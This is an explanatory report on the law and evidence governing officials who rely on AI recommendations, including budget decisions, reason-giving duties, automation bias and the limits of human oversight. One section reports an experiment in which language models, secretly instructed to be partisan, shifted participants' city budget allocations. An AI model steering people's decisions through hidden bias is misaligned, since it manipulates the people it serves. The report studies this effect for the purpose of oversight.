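The official who holds a legal power to decide must be the one who uses it. An English court applied this rule in 1970 to a company that wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to allow such digging only if the agriculture minister did not object. The court quashed the refusal because, although the housing minister could ask for his colleague's advice and give it great weight, he had in effect let his colleague decide. A minister who signs whatever a model recommends would be open to the same challenge.

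Following a fixed rule is less of a problem, as long as somebody can depart from it. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the government refused it a grant under a policy of paying nothing towards items costing less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970, holding that a department with many applications could adopt such a policy if it would still listen to anyone with something new to say. Officials can probably treat a model's recommendations the same way. Where the legislature has written the formula into law, as Congress did for school grants, officials have no discretion and must apply it.

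English courts have accepted since 1943 that civil servants can decide in a minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook for British government departments, lets ministers choose which business to delegate to officials and on what conditions. It is less clear whether a minister can delegate to software in the same way.

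That uncertainty can hurt people who rely on what an agency tells them, as an Australian case shows. The tax office sent a man a letter, produced from a computer template, saying it would accept a lump sum that included the interest on his debt. After he paid, the office asked for more interest. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest, because no official had actually reached that conclusion. One judge dissented, partly because people need to be able to rely on what the government tells them.

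Rules about giving reasons vary more. The EU's institutions must state reasons for their legal acts, while English law has no general duty to give them, although courts require them in many situations. Where the duty exists, "the model recommended it" would be a poor answer because it doesn't explain to library users why their council thought repairing roads mattered more than keeping a branch open.

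### When a minister overrules spending advice

The UK has a formal procedure for a minister who wants to spend money against official advice. The permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant in a department, is also its accounting officer. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, explains that this makes the permanent secretary directly accountable to Parliament for the department's spending. The role comes with four tests:

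- regularity: the law permits the spending
- propriety: the spending meets Parliament's standards for handling public money
- value for money: the benefits justify the cost
- feasibility: the department can actually carry out the plan

An accounting officer who thinks a plan fails any of these raises it with the minister. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer must ask for a written instruction, called a ministerial direction. The accounting officer then carries out the decision, and the minister bears responsibility for it. According to the government's collection *Ministerial Directions*, the presumption since 2011 has been that departments will publish these instructions.

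The Institute for Government's list of directions includes one about the Pacers, cheap trains from the 1980s that ran in northern England. In February 2015 the transport secretary, Patrick McLoughlin, directed officials to make new rail operators withdraw the trains, although the department had assessed this as poor value for money. McLoughlin argued that the uncomfortable trains did not fit the government's plans for the northern economy. Passengers and taxpayers could see the result of the analysis, who had rejected it and why.

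The same procedure can handle advice from a model, but it starts with the accounting officer's own judgement. If a minister rejects a model's recommendation and the accounting officer agrees, the minister doesn't need to issue a direction. Suppose instead that a minister wants to cut 5 million from library grants because a language model suggested it, and nobody in the department can say what the grants achieve. The accounting officer could object on value for money, and the minister would then have to put the instruction in writing. But the accounting officer will find it hard to object if the department no longer has analysts who can rework the figures.

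A direction moves responsibility to the minister, but it can't make unlawful spending lawful. The procedure applies to central government, so it doesn't help with the town council.

### Four AI rules and one transfer

Several governments have added rules for AI and other automated systems. The table shows how four of the best known apply to the council's model.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it covers | The council's transfer |
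|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI systems, with related duties for users | Listed uses, such as assessing a person's claim for benefits | Not covered |
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that handle personal data | Decisions about a person based solely on automated processing | Not covered |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Most federal departments | Systems that make or support decisions about a client | Not covered |
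| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects | Not covered, but arguable if a federal agency made the transfer |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses as exhaustive. The entry closest to public spending covers evaluating whether a natural person is eligible for essential benefits or services, and granting, reducing or reclaiming them. A system that shares out limited hours of home care among eligible people is therefore high-risk. This entry does not cover the council's model, because the model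 does not evaluate individuals.

The entry on roads doesn't apply either, because it covers only safety components. In its examples, the Commission treats a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic to improve its flow.

The council's model could come under the Act if the council connected it to a second model that ranks residents for home care. The Commission would treat the two as one system if their joint outputs materially influenced decisions about individuals. The budget model could then be part of a high-risk system even though its code was unchanged. The council couldn't avoid this just by adding a human reviewer, because the classification depends on the system's purpose.

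These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems they are already using by the December 2027 date. A council that installs a benefits system in November 2027 could have almost three years before it must comply, unless the system's design changes significantly.

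Since May 2018, GDPR Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The word "solely" seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process and calling that person the decision-maker.

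The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would say it had made no decision.

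By the same reasoning, a benefits office whose caseworkers nearly always follow a score may already be making automated decisions. Library users can't rely on the ruling, because the council's model has not scored any of them. But an auditor could still apply the court's test to the council. If the council has approved every transfer the model recommended, the auditor has good reason to ask whether the councillors are still making the decisions.

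Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers systems that only advise the officer making the final decision, and it covers simple rule-based software as well as AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It binds about 97 federal institutions, so it doesn't apply to a town council. It probably wouldn't apply to a federal department's decision to move 5 million from library grants to road grants either, because it covers only administrative decisions, which affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily when AI supports policy decisions.

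The boundary can produce odd results. The directive would apply if the department's model recommended refusing one bookshop's application for 5,000, but probably not if it recommended taking 5 million from every library in the country.

Where the rules apply, the department must publish an assessment of the system's impact before using it. The text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* before its latest amendment sets four levels of impact. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision, and at the highest, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must also approve the system. The June 2025 amendment strengthened testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

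Of the four rules, the American one comes closest to covering the division of money among groups. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the memorandum known as M-25-21, includes AI that is a principal basis for decisions significantly affecting "an individual or entity's access to critical government resources or services". A public library system is an entity, so if a federal agency used a model to cut library grants, the libraries could argue that the memorandum applied. The agency might reply that the grants weren't critical, or that the model was only one of many things it considered.

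Agencies must test such systems before use and assess their impact in writing. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies must also provide human oversight and, when appropriate, a human review and a chance to appeal. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so the libraries couldn't use it to sue. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations, although the agency must publish a summary of the waiver.

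Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. In April 2025, the government cancelled humanities grants after staff had screened them with ChatGPT. That screening would plausibly have met the definition, but the deadline was still a year away.

All four rules were written mainly with identifiable people or organisations in mind, for good reasons. Someone who loses a benefit can suffer serious harm and has no vote on the case. Councillors vote on a budget in public, and residents can vote them out. If every resident could appeal against every budget line, it would also be nearly impossible to pass a budget. But the council's public vote protects residents less when councillors don't know what the model assumed.

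### Older law that does reach budgets

Some general laws apply to collective choices whether or not officials used a model. English councils must provide a "comprehensive and efficient" library service under an Act of 1964. They must also consider how their decisions affect people who share characteristics such as age, disability or race.

In 2011 the High Court quashed cuts to libraries in Gloucestershire and Somerset because the councils had not properly considered the effect on groups protected by equality law. Campaigners in the London borough of Brent lost a similar case that year. The courts reviewed how each council had reached its decision, not whether libraries deserved the money more than other services. A council that loses such a case can usually make the same decision again after a better analysis.

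The equality duty extends to software that a public body buys. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against a Welsh police force that had used facial recognition without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of the software confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. A council would probably still have the same duty if its supplier refused to explain a budget model.

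Consultation law can also make it risky to rely on a single recommendation. The London borough of Haringey asked residents about a plan to reduce help with council tax and implied that it had no real alternative, although it could have raised the tax, used its reserves or cut other services. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the consultation was unlawful because residents needed to know about the options Haringey had rejected. If the model presents only the transfer from libraries to roads, the council may have no alternatives to show residents, so it should ask for them before it consults.

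These protections vary with national law, and they work only if somebody notices the problem, finds a lawyer and acts within weeks or months.

### When a calculation replaced legal authority

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation to recover debts, not to divide a budget, but it shows what can happen when nobody in charge first settles what the law allows. Officials treated the result of a calculation as if it gave them the power to demand money.

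Australian law based welfare benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. In 2014, lawyers at the social services department advised that using a yearly average of earnings did not fit the law. The proposal to ministers the following year did not mention that new legislation was needed, and the government went ahead without it.

People who appealed often won, but this did not stop the scheme. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averages alone could not establish a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings in court, where a judgment would have been public and affected everyone. It cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases and kept sending notices to other people.

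The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay a supposed debt. The court declared the demand invalid. A class action settlement provided about 1.8 billion Australian dollars in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars in compensation.

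Some newer AI rules would not have covered it, because M-25-21 and the EU AI Act both exclude systems that follow only rules written by people. Canada's directive probably would have applied, because it covers rule-based systems that replace an official's judgement. Deciding whether someone owed a debt had previously taken judgement, and no law told officials to use an average. Those facts would have weakened any claim by a department that averaging was only a calculation and therefore exempt from the directive.

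An official can check any recommended transfer the same way, by asking which legal provision allows the government to use this number for this purpose. If the answer only describes how the model works, officials still need to identify the legal authority.

### Explaining rules that AI helped to write

Having the power to decide may not be enough if the official can't explain the decision. This became a dispute in 2026 in the United States, where federal agencies have been experimenting with AI in rulemaking, the process of writing and repealing regulations. Newhouse (2026) reported in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials warned that courts might overturn the results, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*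 (2026).

The risk comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which an agency that wants to make or repeal a regulation must usually publish its proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. Courts then check whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its reasoning. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

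Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments on a new rule and uses a language model to summarise them. The summary omits one engineer's comment that the agency's estimate counts the same saving twice. If the agency never answers that comment, a court could send the rule back, as it could if an employee had missed the comment. The legal problem would be the missing answer, not the use of AI. A model that helped staff find and answer every serious objection could make the rule easier to defend.

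Using a model to write the reasons for a choice after someone has made it is riskier. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the government's reason for it appeared contrived. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any decision in seconds. If an agency relies on such a justification, its own records, including the prompts, may show that the justification came after the decision.

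This duty to explain applies to budgets only in a limited way. In the 1980s the US Indian Health Service closed a programme that treated disabled Native American children in the Southwest and moved its resources to a nationwide effort. Families sued, but in 1993 the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts could not review how an agency divides a lump sum that Congress has left to its discretion. An agency that moved 5 million from libraries to roads within such a sum would probably not have to justify the choice to a judge, whether the proposal came from an official or a model. Congress can change that by writing conditions into the appropriation, such as a requirement that the agency publish its reasons before it moves any money.

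## Testing whether officials exercise judgement over recommendations

The law can require an official to make a decision without ensuring that the official thinks about it. Some people accept a machine's advice without enough checking, which is called automation bias. Others follow it mainly when it agrees with what they already believed, which is called selective adherence. An official who does either signs the same form as one who checked every figure, so a government needs some other way to tell them apart.

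### What a count of overrides hides

An office can easily count how often its officials override a system, but the count doesn't show whether they were right to do so. Suppose a grants office receives 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and its officials override 10. If 4 of those overrides correct wrong recommendations and the other 6 replace sound ones with mistakes, the number of errors rises from 20 to 22. The table compares this office, B, with two others that have the same override rate of 5 per cent.

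| Office | Wrong recommendations corrected | Sound recommendations spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 30 |

If all errors do equal harm, overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. In office B, ten overrides chosen at random would have included one wrong recommendation on average and left 28 errors. The officials found four times as many wrong recommendations as that, but their overrides still made the results slightly worse because nine in ten of the office's recommendations were sound.

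Two rates describe their performance better than the override rate does. They missed 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and spoiled 3.3 per cent of the sound ones:

errors after review = wrong × share missed + sound × share spoiled = 20 × 0.8 + 180 × 0.033 = 22

The same officials would do more harm if they reviewed recommendations from a more accurate system. If only 2 of the 200 recommendations were wrong and the two rates stayed the same, their review would raise the number of errors from 2 to about 8.

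An office doesn't normally know which of its recommendations are wrong, but it can test officials by planting errors. Testers take cases whose right answer they have established independently, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, and mix them all into the officials' ordinary work. Among these cases, the share of wrong recommendations that officials reject measures how often they catch errors, and the share of correct recommendations they reject measures how often they introduce errors. The testers withdraw the planted cases before anyone loses money.

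A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often officials catch errors. If they catch 4 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. If they catch 20 of 100, the range narrows to between 13 and 29 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, because an official who notices an obvious error, such as a village with a population of nine million, may still miss a count that is 20 per cent too low.

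### Good and bad advice for caseworkers and doctors

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) planted errors in advice to caseworkers in Los Angeles. The 125 caseworkers in the study worked for non-profit organisations that help people apply for benefits such as food assistance, and each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food assistance rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong, from none to 21.

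| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers accepted wrong suggestions and rejected correct ones. On the easiest questions, which they could mostly answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct scored 65 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the control group, but they still rejected the correct answer about a third of the time.

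The caseworkers had agreed not to consult other tools, so the experiment may exaggerate how often a wrong suggestion would mislead someone who could check a rulebook. They may also have been less careful than with a real application, since 37 per cent failed an attention check. The researchers kept these caseworkers in the main results because caseworkers also have many demands on their attention at work. Excluding them gave similar results.

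Doctors also sometimes reject good advice and accept bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the answers that 46 physicians gave to medical questions with and without a language model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 71 to 83 per cent. Physicians switched answers 64 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their answers 65 per cent of the time when they were right and the model was wrong.

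When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted 77 per cent of its helpful corrections, compared with 34 per cent without one. But they also resisted only 35 per cent of its harmful corrections, compared with 92 per cent without a citation. Citations would therefore have reduced the number of overrides, but the drop alone would not show whether the doctors were learning more from the model or giving in to it more.

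Sources had a better effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment in which 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Clickable sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both, but they relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The result may differ from the doctors' because a source helps only readers who open it and compare it with the answer. If so, references in an AI-drafted briefing are a safeguard only if the ministry's staff have time to check them.

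### Whether a person improves on the software

Many offices add a human reviewer because they assume two judgements are better than one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, all of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations so that they could average results from different tasks.

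People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, when the task was to choose among fixed options. Writing and other creative tasks showed an average gain of 0.19, although this could have been due to chance.

The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. If people were better than the software, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the software was better, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with leaving the software alone. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same type of interface:

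| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the software. This is consistent with the grants office calculation, where review does more harm as the system's errors become rarer. It weakens the common argument that human reviewers improve accuracy, but does not affect the legal and democratic reasons for having an official decide.

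These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current generation of language models. In over 95 per cent of the combinations, a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision. Only three experiments divided a task in advance so that the AI did the parts it was better at. The average therefore mainly reflects people making decisions with AI advice, which is the usual arrangement in government.

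Most of the participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the average and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. A typical participant did 30 cases in one session with no practice. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range includes zero.

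The difference makes sense, because people can learn which explanations to trust only if they find out which answers were right. But no experiment in the set varied only the feedback, so the studies that provided it may also have differed in other ways.

### When officials follow the advice they like

In the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for both tendencies in three experiments, published in 2023. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

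The second study, with 904 people, produced the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, again showed no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either.

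The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families, many of foreign background, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible but hard to test, and such alertness could fade. The finding on automation bias is only that people didn't defer to a machine more than to a human expert, and they could have deferred too much to both.

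Other Dutch officials did appear to follow advice selectively. In a 2023 experiment with 124 police officers, Friso Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers do nothing wrong by agreeing with good advice, but if they follow only the advice they already agree with, the system won't correct many of their mistakes.

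Following advice only some of the time doesn't protect people from its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI, some a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

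Participants followed both systems to the same limited extent. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Without AI, they favoured women; with the fair AI, they favoured neither sex; and with the generic AI, they favoured men. The generic AI reversed the direction of the discrimination, yet participants rejected its advice so often that an auditor might have concluded it had little influence.

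Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, meaning too little trust in the software, because most participants would have earned more by always following it. The participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. They seem to have added the machine's bias to their own, rather than following the advice only when it suited them. In interviews, some asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

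Participants in an American experiment relied on the advice more heavily. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 people screening job candidates mirrored an AI's racial bias, even when that bias was only moderate. A government can't apply the rates from these hiring and lending experiments to its own staff, because how closely people follow advice varies so much with the task and the way they receive the advice.

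### Clerks in Poland and screeners in Pennsylvania

Poland began sorting unemployed people into three groups in 2014. A computer assigned each person to a group by scoring their answers to a set of questions, and the group largely determined what help they could get. People in the third group, which the system rated furthest from finding work, had access to few of the usual programmes. Employment office clerks could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

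On its own, this figure has the same weakness as the override rate in the grants office. If the computer had chosen the right group 99.5 per cent of the time, the clerks would have had little to change. The figure could also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who wanted a different result could have recorded an answer differently. The reported reasons for the low rate are better evidence that many clerks weren't exercising much judgement. They had little time, worried about how their supervisors would react, and often believed the computer was more objective than they were. The government abandoned the system after a 2018 ruling by the Constitutional Tribunal.

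In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since 2016, a model has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the long-term risk that the child will enter foster care. For a time, a software fault made some of these scores wrong, and nobody told the screeners. This accidentally created the same conditions as a test in which someone deliberately plants errors.

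Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they found that screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even when departing from the score required a supervisor's approval.

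The Allegheny screeners had heard what the caller said had happened, while the model's score came from the family's administrative records. A Polish clerk had a short interview and much the same information as the computer. This probably explains part of the difference between the two places, though the cases differ in many other ways, including how serious a mistake could be. Screeners who rejected the faulty scores in Allegheny often made decisions closer to the correctly calculated score, but that score is still only an estimate, so this doesn't prove that they were right about the child.

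In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a more modest use of AI with Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. Before deciding a claim, these officials often have to ask the worker and the employer further questions, such as why someone quit. The researchers built a system that suggests topics and drafts the questions, which officials can edit or delete. They compared officials using the system with officials working without it on real past claims, and a quality assurance team assessed the results.

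The officials rated the system highly, and the questions they produced with it were much better than those in the historical files. But officials who worked without it in the same test did just as well, and just as quickly. If the test had not included them, Colorado would have credited the software with an improvement that probably came from the test itself, perhaps because people take more care when their work will be assessed. The system may have made different officials' questions more alike, which could matter to claimants, because their results can depend on who handles their case.

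### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the scholar Ben Green argues that poor human review can be worse than none. Green looked at 41 policies that called for such oversight and objected that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and their overrides can introduce mistakes and bias.

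Green's second objection is that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a bad system. Suppose an agency wants a model that would wrongly refuse a tenth of disability claims. The agency would struggle to defend using the model without human review. Adding a clerk who can overrule the model makes the proposal look much safer, even if the clerk catches only one mistake in twenty. When a claimant then suffers harm, the agency can blame the clerk, who had no say in buying the model and has six minutes per case. The engineer who wrote the contract-cancelling script at the US Department of Veterans Affairs also pointed to human review, although staff had too little time to do it properly.

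Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show, with evidence from tests, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public and elected representatives could then examine that case and reject it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly concludes from the Joint Research Centre's experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This finding is awkward for the EU because its AI Act relies on such oversight.

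There are good replies to parts of this argument. Allegheny's screeners did notice faulty scores, so oversight can work when reviewers have their own information. A clerk who catches only one mistake in twenty still helps the person in that case, and the review is worthwhile if the clerk doesn't introduce too many errors elsewhere. Without the requirement for human review, a government might automate the decision completely, as Australia did with its welfare debts, rather than drop the system.

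Green's proposal avoids most of these objections because it would keep reviewers where tests show that they help. But a committee that approves algorithms can also sign without thinking, especially if the agency that wants the system pays for the tests. To apply the argument to a proposed system, officials can ask whether they would approve it if nobody reviewed its output. If they wouldn't, their approval depends on the reviewers, and they need figures on how many mistakes those reviewers catch and how many they add.

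### Dividing a budget after talking to a biased model

Most of this evidence concerns questions with a right answer or decisions about one person. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is closer to budgeting. The researchers asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide its remaining money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant proposed a division, discussed it with a language model for at least three messages, and then made a final choice. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed some copies of the model to be liberal and others to be conservative, and left the rest neutral.

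The table shows, in percentage points of the total, how participants' budgets changed after they talked with a model of the opposite political leaning.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In a city with 100 million to divide, about 5 million would have moved into or out of education after conversations averaging five messages. Participants' views change a little whenever they discuss a budget, so the fairest comparison is with the neutral model. Compared with that model, the shifts on education and veterans among these Democrats, and on education and public safety among these Republicans, were too large to attribute to chance. The other four shifts were less certain.

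Only 54 per cent of the people who had a biased model recognised the bias, and those people moved about as much as the rest. The groups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed to move slightly less, but this evidence is weak too.

The conservative and liberal models used similar persuasive techniques, but the conservative model's output emphasised keeping citizens safe and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal model's emphasised a more equal society. A reader checking for false statements might have found none.

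Participants had also settled on a budget before the model commented. Forming one's own view first is sensible, but in this experiment people still changed their budgets afterwards. The researchers could measure the model's influence only because they had a record of the initial budgets.

The participants had no voters or finance department to answer to. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and its instructions made it more partisan than an ordinary commercial product. The researchers also measured opinions immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted until a budget vote months later.

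A longer experiment found much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used an AI assistant that resembled popular ones. The assistant brought up arguments for or against a universal basic income, but only when a conversation turned to a related subject, such as household finances. After eight weeks, these arguments had barely changed the voters' views.

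The two results are compatible because the voters had come to the assistant for something else, while the pretend mayors had asked for comments on a decision they were about to make. Nearly half of the mayors asked for the model's opinion. A finance official who asks a model to review a draft budget is in the same position as the mayors.

### How far this carries over to real budgets

None of these experiments involved ministers or finance officials dividing real money. The OECD lists automation bias and selective adherence among the errors civil servants may make when they use AI to design policy, and says more research is needed.

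Budget officials should be better at spotting mistakes than a lone caseworker, because a ministry that loses 5 million to a wrong figure has staff who can find the error and a strong reason to look. Nobody has that reason when an error helps every ministry, as an overoptimistic revenue forecast does, or when it hurts people who have no ministry to argue for them.

Learning from budget decisions is harder, though. A caseworker can find out within weeks whether an answer about food assistance was right. An official who overrides a recommendation on school buildings may wait ten years, and by then births, house prices and two elections will also have affected the result. Berger and colleagues note that delayed and noisy feedback obstructs learning, and feedback on budget decisions is both. An override count is also even less informative for budgets than for a grants office, because one override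 worth 300 million can matter more than a hundred small ones.

Planted errors can still test officials on the parts of a budget that have right answers. Testers could enter the same programme under two names, understate a cost by a factor of ten, or put a pension line below its legal minimum, and see who notices. They can't plant a wrong division of money between vaccination and ambulances, because people would disagree about whether it was wrong. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán treated large departures from actual European spending as signs of bias in language models' budgets. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but if a ministry marked its officials against last year's spending, it would be testing whether they resist change.

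For those choices, a ministry can measure how much a recommendation influences its analysts without deciding who is right. Suppose a language model is asked the same question twice and recommends 2 million for the ambulance service in one draft and 3 million in the other. The ministry sends the first draft to ten analysts and the second to ten others, assigned at random, and gives both groups the same evidence. If the first group recommends 2.2 million on average and the second 2.8 million, the gap between the groups is 60 per cent of the difference between the drafts. Patients' needs cannot justify that gap, because both groups had the same evidence about them. With 20 analysts, the test would detect a gap of this size only if analysts who saw the same draft mostly agreed to within about half a million.

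Selective adherence is harder to judge in a budget than in a hiring decision. A clerk who accepts a low score only for applicants from a minority is discriminating. A minister who promised voters better rural health care, and who accepts only the recommendations that favour it, may be keeping that promise. The same selectivity is a problem when the recommendation is a factual estimate. A minister who accepts a forecast of rural patient numbers when it is high, but asks for a new one when it is low, is letting a preference bias the estimate. A ministry can check its files for this by comparing how often ministers sent back forecasts that supported their plans and forecasts that didn't, and how accurate each kind of forecast turned out to be.

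## Setting up the review, the decision and the record

Officials can exercise judgement only if the budget timetable gives them time for it. A seven-step procedure can build in that time. The example used here is an invented city with 100 million for next year's capital budget, which pays for long-lasting things such as buildings and bridges. The city has bought software that estimates what each proposed project would achieve and searches for the best combination.

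| Step | Working days in this city | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Officials fix the goals, weights and protected commitments | 4 | Argument |
| 2. Staff write their own estimates before seeing the system's | 15 | Experiments on other tasks, with mixed results |
| 3. The system returns several options and states what would change their order | 2 | Mostly argument |
| 4. Someone outside the project challenges the options | 8 | Audits of other systems |
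| 5. A named official decides and gives reasons | 1 | One experiment with students |
| 6. The council and the public receive the options, the weights and a statement of the system's part | 4 | Argument |
| 7. Staff compare results with forecasts and practise working without the system | 16 | Mostly argument |

At 600 a day, these 50 days would cost 30,000, a tiny share of the budget. Time is the bigger obstacle, because 34 of those days fall in the weeks before the vote.

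Nobody appears to have tested the seven steps together. Several overlap with the CRAFT principles of July 2026. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency as principles for policymakers. Control comes first, and means that people choose what a model does and can still do the work without it. The principles draw on a webinar and published research, but the paper does not test any of them.

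### Fixing the goals before the system runs

The council first sets aside 28 million for signed contracts and 12 million for a bridge repair that the law requires. It then agrees that the other 60 million should serve two goals, protecting homes from flooding and giving residents a basic service, such as a clinic, within a 15-minute walk. Councillors see how much the projects could do for each goal, but they don't see the projects ranked. They vote to count one protected home as much as four residents who gain a service.

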